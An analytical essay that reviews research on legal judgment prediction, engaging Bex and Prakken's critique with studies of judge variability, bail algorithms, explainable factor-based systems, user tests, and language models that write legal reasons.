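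The removed decisions offer some support to Bex and Prakken. Manchanda and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and traced every one to a form error, information from outside the county, or details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the judge granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the assault was more serious. A decision that looks arbitrary in a database can therefore be a response to the facts of the case. But missing details also affect comparisons within one magistrate's cases, so they do not obviously explain the gap between 76% and 55%.

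French custody law gives judges unusual freedom because it lists factors they may consider without ranking them. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used 18,937 appeal rulings on where a child should live. He trained a separate model for each of 13 judges and a general model on rulings by other judges, then tested both on rulings by each of the 13. With one type of algorithm, the judge's own model scored higher for all 13 judges, by between 0.2 and 14.6 points of macro-F1, with a median of 4.5. With two other types, it scored higher for nine.

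This suggests that judges have their own habits, but each test set held only 62 to 165 rulings. Many of the judges also sat in different cities, so a model could learn local circumstances along with the judge's preferences. And Zambrano counted one ruling per child, so if one sibling's ruling was in the training set and another's in the test set, the judge's own model had been trained on nearly the same case, an advantage the general model did not have.

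Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, found a similar pattern in 13,937 decisions of UK employment tribunals. Adding the judge's identity to the input of a fine-tuned language model raised its macro-F1 from 57.2 to 60.1. They also kept the text of each case fixed and replaced the judge with 32 others in turn, which changed the predicted probabilities. The swap measures how much the model relies on the judge's identity, not what another judge would have decided. Because the case descriptions came from finished judgments, the identity may partly help the model interpret a judge's way of writing.

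None of these three studies gave the same file to several judges. Zambrano would have preferred that experiment, but reports that judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

### If obedient judges made fewer mistakes

Bex and Prakken credit Giovanni Sartor, a professor of legal informatics at Bologna, with the hardest objection to their critique. He argues that if research showed that judges make fewer mistakes by always following the algorithm than by studying the particulars of each case, it would be more rational for them to follow it.

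An algorithm can make fewer errors than the judges it learned from if their mistakes are partly random. For example, if nine judges each find the right answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 90% of the time. An algorithm that learned the majority's answer would be right more often than any one of them, although it would also copy any mistake that most of them share.

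In bail cases, a model that predicts judges' decisions seems to have outperformed the judges by a standard other than their own decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions, not defendants' behaviour. Following the model would have reduced crime, which Kleinberg's team measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by more than the judges' own decisions did.

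Bail decisions are easier to check for errors than most, because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and researchers can later see what released defendants did. Most lawsuits have no comparable outcome to check against. Legal experts would have to review the decisions in contract disputes to count the mistakes, and where they disagreed there might be no agreed error rate to reduce. Bex and Prakken grant for the sake of argument that research could settle the matter, but their remark in the Dutch article that law often has no clear objective truth is a reason to doubt it.

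Bex and Prakken concede that if research showed that an algorithm reduced errors, a legal system that wanted above all to minimise errors in the long run would have no principled reason to reject it. But they think that most legal procedures aim mainly at individual justice in the case at hand, and they leave the choice between the two aims to legal policy. They draw a comparison with a bank that decides on loans and wants to limit its losses over thousands of customers. The bank can rationally rely on statistics about classes of people, but the individual customer wants it to consider everything that sets them apart from their class.

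This comparison overstates the conflict between reducing errors and doing justice in individual cases. Suppose that judges decide 150 out of 1,000 cases wrongly and that following the algorithm would reduce this to 100, by correcting 90 wrong decisions and replacing 40 right ones with wrong ones. The corrections that lower the error rate would also bring individual justice to the people in those 90 cases. A bank's interest in its total losses can conflict with a customer's interest in a loan, but a court has no comparable interest of its own, since its errors are wrongs to the people before it.

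The people in the other 40 cases still have a serious complaint, because the court had the facts that would have led to the right decision and did not look at them. Parties are normally entitled to have a judge consider their evidence, and they may value this even when it makes a mistake slightly more likely. An error rate alone also gives wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equal weight. So Bex and Prakken are right that fewer errors would not settle the matter, but the reasons here are the right to be heard and the way errors fall on different people.

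Bex and Prakken also argue that always following the algorithm would very likely break current procedural rules, while letting judges weigh its prediction against the particulars of the case might lose the advantage of using it.

### What judges do with advice

One of the critics' worries is a "herd effect", in which hurried judges follow whatever the system suggests. In *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* (2023), Sartor and his Bologna colleague Federico Galli reply that any collection of precedents can have this effect, even on paper. They argue that we must either keep past decisions from judges altogether or accept that those decisions should influence them, whether one at a time or as statistics. They recommend training judges to understand the statistics and building systems that show competing lines of case law with the reasons for each, so that a judge can knowingly follow the minority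 line.

Predictions are only partly comparable to precedents. A judge can read the reasons in a precedent and explain why the new case is different, but can't do this with a prediction that comes without reasons. Galli and Sartor largely accept this, calling systems that predict outcomes mostly useless if they cannot explain their predictions. They would let the judge treat an explained prediction as one aid among many, like notes from staff, whereas Bex and Prakken would have the judge consider the explanation and disregard the prediction.

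Galli and Sartor take more seriously the worry that the law would stop developing if judges always followed past majorities. Developers can give recent cases more weight or link each case to the statute it applied, but these remedies only partly solve the problem. Galli and Sartor imagine a judge who is about to apply a rule that courts have applied a thousand times without controversy, then realizes that it may conflict with the constitution. They doubt that an AI system could easily notice such a conflict.

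Whether judges would become lazy is an empirical question. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of risk-assessment tools, mostly in the United States, finds no evidence of over-reliance. Judges often override the tools, and in one programme the tool's influence declined over time. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations of a widely used risk score 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen the score.

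It can be sensible for judges to override the algorithm. Another study in the review found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor indicator of the risk of misconduct.

These results count against the fear that judges will become lazy, but also against hopes of a large benefit. Errors fall in Sartor's thought experiment because the judges always follow the predictor, which real judges don't do. However, the evidence may not apply to decision predictors. A judge given a risk score must still decide what to do about the risk, whereas a decision predictor gives a complete answer that a busy judge could more easily copy.

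### Uses outside the judge's decision

Bex and Prakken welcome decision predictors in legal research, where they could reveal the influence of politics on judges or show that some courts are stricter than others. Zambrano's study of French custody rulings illustrates what researchers might learn. When he removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the input, F1 fell by as much as 30 points. Removing information about parental behaviour, including abuse, neglect and addiction, changed little. French judges may still treat abuse as decisive, since the data recorded abuse by the father in only about 7% of rulings, and a factor that decides so few cases may barely affect the overall score.

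In France, reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with code words before linking judges to outcomes.

Bex and Prakken reject the proposal by Aletras and colleagues that the Court use predictions to prioritise its cases. They say that a predicted outcome contains no information about efficiency, and that a court that wants to manage its workload should predict how long cases will take. But a court may want to hear likely violations first because victims are waiting, not to save time. Their main argument has less force here, because ordering thousands of applications is more like a gambler's problem, where predictions only need to be right often enough, than like a judge's problem of deciding a single case.

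Bex and Prakken also accept that litigants can use predictions to decide whether to sue or settle. Some people worry that this will encourage forum shopping, in which parties file wherever they are most likely to win. They reply that lawyers have always done this, and that courts could use the same statistics to reduce the differences between courts.

By 2024 Prakken had become more cautious about whether predictions help litigants. He said they might be useful if a stable set of features describes the area of law, there is enough data, and the system can hold a dialogue with the user. He added that this requires knowledge representation, in which people encode legal concepts in a form a computer can reason with. His caution makes sense for someone with a single dispute, who knows the details of the case and cannot make up for a loss in later cases. Still, that person has to decide whether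 to sue and, unlike a judge, need not justify the decision in law, so a rough probability may be better than none.

According to figures that Zambrano collected from earlier studies, always predicting that the US Supreme Court will rule for the petitioner, the party that asked it to take the case, is right nearly 68% of the time. The algorithm by Katz and colleagues was hardly better, at 70%. The combined forecasts of people in FantasySCOTUS, a prediction contest, were right in 80.8% of 450 cases, or about 13 more in every 100 than always picking the petitioner. The studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but an improvement of that size would be valuable to a company that must prepare for a ruling. It would help the lawyer arguing the case much less, because a forecast alone does not show which argument might change the result.

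## Whether predictors can give legal reasons

A forecast would help that lawyer more if it came with legal reasons. Bex and Prakken think judges should consult a predictor only for such reasons. They want judges to treat the reasons like a journal article or a colleague's advice, and to ignore the predictor's test score.

General evidence of quality does matter earlier, when a court decides whether to give its judges access to a system, just as it decides which law journals to provide. But a judge doesn't adopt an article's conclusion because the journal is good. Bex and Prakken add that the same holds even for a system whose explanations are usually acceptable. The test score covers all the cases in the test set, not just those to which a particular explanation's reasons apply, so it is simpler to assess the explanation itself.

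Bex and Prakken therefore exclude predictors that use metadata. They also exclude text-based predictors, because nobody can tell from the output whether a prediction rests on legal grounds. That leaves systems built on legal factors or rules.

### Explanations from factors and rules

A factor-based predictor can give a reason lawyers would recognise. Bex and Prakken imagine one for a trade-secret dispute: the plaintiff will win because plaintiffs won earlier cases in which the information gave a competitive advantage, even though competitors could have reverse-engineered the product in those cases too. A judge can look up those cases and check the comparison.

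Bex and Prakken are more guarded about systems that learn the link between factors and outcomes statistically, and leave open whether these can produce acceptable legal explanations. Such a system could report how often it is right when the same factors are present, but that is another frequency. It could also list similar cases, but a list does not explain why the similarities should decide the matter.

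Knowledge-based systems derive the outcome by applying an explicit model of legal reasoning, so they can show the steps. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (T.Y.S.S., Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes how HYPO, an early system for trade-secret law, built an argument. It first cited the precedent that shared the most factors with the new case. For the other side, it pointed out a difference between the two cases and cited a counterexample. Finally, for the first side, it distinguished the counterexample from the new case. A judge could follow this exchange and disagree with any step.

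Giving legal reasons takes more manual work. Besides marking the factors in each case, which Bex and Prakken call "very labour-intensive", people must build the model of the law. This work can improve accuracy as well as explanations. In the trade-secret research, accuracy was highest, at 91%, when people had also entered the relations between factors and decisions by hand.

Hybrid systems use language processing to identify the facts or factors to which a legal model is then applied. Bex's *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law* describes one that the Dutch police introduced in 2018 for complaints about online fraud. It extracts basic facts from the complainant's story, then uses explicit legal rules to infer whether this may be fraud and to explain the result. Mumford et al. used a version of BERT to identify legal factors in the text of European Court of Human Rights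 cases, and a hand-built model of the law to derive the outcome from those factors.

With a hybrid, people don't have to code each case, but the legal interpretation moves into the neural network. The rules explain what follows once a factor is present, but not why the network found it present, which may be what the parties dispute.

### Tests with users

Bex and Prakken argue that even a well-designed knowledge-based system needs two kinds of test. Legal experts should judge whether its explanations are acceptable, and experiments with real decision makers should test whether the explanations improve their decisions. A high accuracy score does not show that the explanations are acceptable or that they improve decisions.

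In his 2024 talk, Prakken gave examples from the early days of AI, including a 1970s test of a program called MYCIN. The program and eight medical experts each diagnosed infections and proposed treatments, and three senior experts rated the results. MYCIN got the best ratings. There was no answer key, so the raters' judgments served as a common standard for the people and the program.

The Tessec system helped Dutch civil servants decide on social benefits. In a 1989 laboratory study, civil servants made better decisions with it than without it. A 1991 study found errors in 34 of 50 files before an office introduced Tessec and in 18 of 50 afterwards. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although other changes at the office could have contributed.

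The third example, CATO, is a successor of HYPO that taught law students to argue from precedents. Researchers compared students who used it in a legal writing class with students who had a human instructor, and graded the arguments both groups wrote before and after the course. Both groups improved significantly and equally.

These studies show that such tests are feasible, but none tested a decision predictor. MYCIN was a medical system, Tessec helped officials apply benefit rules, and CATO did not predict outcomes. The studies support Bex and Prakken's method more than their hope that a predictor's explanations could help judges.

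Two Dutch projects come closer. In an experiment with more than 1,700 people, the police system told participants that their case was probably not fraud and advised against filing a report. Without an explanation, 40 to 60% filed one anyway. With an explanation, only 20 to 35% did. Bex concludes that explanations increase trust. But the experiment measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. An explanation that makes people more compliant could also make a judge more likely to accept a wrong prediction. (The effect may be smaller in real life. Internal police figures showed that about 60% of actual complainants filed a report against the system's advice, despite the explanation.)

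The other project took place at a Dutch court that handles more than 50 appeals against traffic fines a week. Researchers developed a tool with three paralegals who prepared these cases. The tool extracted the key data, checked deadlines, found similar cases and predicted the outcome, but it could not explain its prediction. The paralegals valued the extracted data and the similar cases but considered the prediction useless without an explanation. They read the parties' arguments themselves. The sample is small, but the paralegals behaved as Bex and Prakken think judges should.

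Tests with users have become more common. Bex cites a 2015 review that found usability tests in only 7% of articles in the field's main journal. In his own informal count for 2023, at least 30% of the articles that presented an application involved users in some way.

### What drives a text-based prediction

Some researchers in language processing had acknowledged that predictors give no reasons before Bex and Prakken published their critique. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, tested neural networks on about 11,500 cases from the Court. They suggested in the introduction that judges could use such models to reach "more consistent and informed judgments", but conceded at the end that the models provide no justification for their predictions.

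One of the networks built by Chalkidis and colleagues produced attention scores, which give some indication of which parts of a text most affect the output. In a case about police violence, the scores were high for the paragraphs about the beating and for words such as "concussion" and "bruises". They were also high for an apparently irrelevant first paragraph and for the name of the city, Kharkiv. The researchers wrote that such scores are far from justifications that lawyers could trust.

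T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, identified misleading cues in this collection. More than a third of the training cases were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible, which the collection labelled "no violation". Almost all of these texts began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, which the other texts lacked. Adding the word "represented" to a case with a violation could flip a model's prediction. Paragraph numbers were another cue to the outcome. Removing them from the test cases lowered a standard model's macro-F1 from 81 to 51.

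They then tried to make the models ignore such cues. Simple algorithms found the most predictive words, and an expert on the Court picked out the legally irrelevant ones. The researchers trained a network so that its internal representation of a case would no longer reveal these words, the country involved or the length of the text.

To see whether this helped, they took 50 cases and compared the paragraphs that most influenced each model with those an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs, they took the model's top ten and counted the overlap. When the task was to predict which articles the Court found violated, random paragraphs matched the expert's choice 37% of the time, the ordinary model's 40% and the corrected model's 46%. The two models had nearly the same prediction scores even though they responded to different parts of a case, which supports Bex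 and Prakken's view that a score does not show the grounds of a prediction. However, the expert's markings are an imperfect standard, since even two legal experts may mark quite different passages, as T.Y.S.S. and colleagues note in their survey.

Judges argue from earlier cases, so Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, compared the precedents judges relied on with the training cases that influenced a model's predictions. They estimated how much the model's error on a new case would change if a given training case were given slightly more weight in training, and checked whether the most influential cases were also the legally relevant ones.

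The highest correlation was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure covers all earlier violations of the articles at issue that matched the new case's outcome, whether or not the judges cited them. No correlation exceeded 0.013 for precedents that the judges did cite. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that even a perfect model could not have exceeded about 0.10, because judges cite so few cases, but the models still fell far short of that. They did worst with precedents that a judge cites to explain why the new case should end differently. Better prediction did not bring better use of precedent. The model with the highest F1, 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the lowest, 0.64, had 0.137.

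The same survey mentions a 2021 pilot study in which Karl Branting and colleagues highlighted the passages to which a model gave most weight, but the 61 participants did not become demonstrably faster or more accurate at predicting the decision. The difficulty of the task may be part of the reason. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon found in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* that people could not classify verdicts accurately from descriptions of the facts alone, whatever their legal background. If lawyers cannot tell the outcome from the facts, highlighting some of those facts will not give them the argument they lack.

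Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, calls researchers' explanations of predictions "too thin" to be usable. She objects that Valvoda and Cotterell used facts written after the decision and did not explain any new predictions. She also warns that language models can write like judges without meeting the standards of legal reasoning, and that researchers often score such text by its overlap with a real judgment's wording. Review by legal experts would be more rigorous, but she considers it costly, subjective and impractical at scale. Bex and Prakken's first test depends on expert review, so these problems affect their proposal too.

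No point-by-point rebuttal of Bex and Prakken appears to exist. Many researchers who build predictors accept that lawyers need reasons and treat providing them as a goal for further research. They have often assumed that better prediction would bring better explanations, but the studies above give little support to that assumption.

### Reasons written by language models

The text-based predictors that Bex and Prakken had in mind in 2021 produced only an outcome. Language models can now write a legal argument for the outcome from the same kind of text, without anyone marking the factors in it. In 2023 Bex called it debatable whether these models could do legal reasoning, because they were not very good at applying statutes and sometimes made up plausible but false material. Prakken's 2024 slides mention them only with a question mark, where he complains that researchers test performance and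 not usefulness.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested the newer systems. They worried that an AI assistant could bring ideological bias into a court, or that parties could manipulate it, and asked whether having to argue in terms of legal doctrine would discipline it. They gave seven language models (counting GPT-5 twice, at two settings) the summaries of 13 cases on freedom of assembly that the Court had circulated before its decisions. Each model had to predict the outcome and write the reasons. The researchers varied the legal material that came with the summary:

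| Material added to the case summary | Correct outcomes | Score for the written reasons (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the legal test | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the Court's guide to its case law | 80% | 0.68 |
| Structured map of legal questions and precedents | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map merged into a plan for the judgment | 96% | 0.78 |

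The outline alone made no significant difference to the models' results, perhaps because they had already learned the test, but material selected for the case did. If doctrine only gave the models words to justify a result they would have reached anyway, it should not have changed their results. Without the selected material, the models could produce general principles but could not cite specific precedents properly.

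The 96% figure warrants some caution. With 13 cases, one case is worth almost 8 percentage points. The newer models may have seen the judgments in training. Two older models could not have seen them, and they improved from 77% to 100% and from 64% to 85%. But the added material included the Court's guide, which dates from 2025, after these two models' training data ended. If the guide discusses any of the 13 judgments, it could have contained the answer. The experiment also measured agreement with the Court, and did not test whether doctrine removes a bias that a model has been given.

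The scores for the reasons matter more to Bex and Prakken's argument, but they are less reliable. Bex and Prakken ask for expert review, whereas other language models, including some of those being tested, gave most of the marks. The scores also had little relation to whether a model predicted the outcomes correctly. With no added material, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted all 13 outcomes correctly and Gemini 3 Pro only five, yet both scored 0.61 for their reasons. One explanation is that Engel and colleagues told the graders not to penalise a model for disagreeing with the Court, because the model had only a summary of the facts. Another is that one can argue well for either side of many cases.

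Fluent reasons can also be baseless, as GPT-6 Luna's confident choices were when none of the legal holdings offered was correct. A judge who uses such a system has to check that each precedent exists and supports the point it is cited for.

### Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

The reasons a language model gives for a prediction may not be what produced it. For example, the model may predict "violation" because of the country involved and then generate a plausible argument about proportionality. Bex and Prakken's position implies that this need not concern the judge. If only the content of an explanation counts, where an argument came from doesn't affect whether it is sound. Judges already assess lawyers' arguments on their merits, even though lawyers argue for whoever pays them. Legal realists have long suspected that judges' own opinions often justify results reached on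 other grounds.

But this view is hard to reconcile with Bex and Prakken's reasons for preferring knowledge-based systems. They say that such a system "can by definition yield a genuine legal explanation" because it derives the outcome by legal reasoning, which is a claim about where the explanation comes from. If origin matters, the judge cannot look at the content alone. Otherwise, the judge should read a language model's argument in the same way as one derived from rules, and their case against text-based predictors no longer applies to systems that write reasons.

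For a single case, Bex and Prakken's emphasis on an argument's content is the better view, provided the judge can check the argument. However, a judge who verifies the precedents a model cites may not notice that it omitted the strongest one on the other side. An opposing lawyer would normally cite that precedent, but a model that writes reasons only for its predicted outcome does not. A safer design would present the best argument for each side, as HYPO did. Such a system would not need to predict anything, and the judge would lose nothing that Bex and Prakken consider useful.

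A judge who reads each explanation on its merits also cannot detect a bias that appears only across many cases. Suppose a model favours governments whenever the arguments are close. Each of its explanations might satisfy a careful judge, because a close case has good reasons on both sides. To find the bias, a court would have to compare outputs over hundreds of cases, or change the country's name in the same file and run the model again. Bex and Prakken allow for such checks when a court decides whether to offer a system to its judges. With language models, the court would have to repeat the checks each time the model changes.
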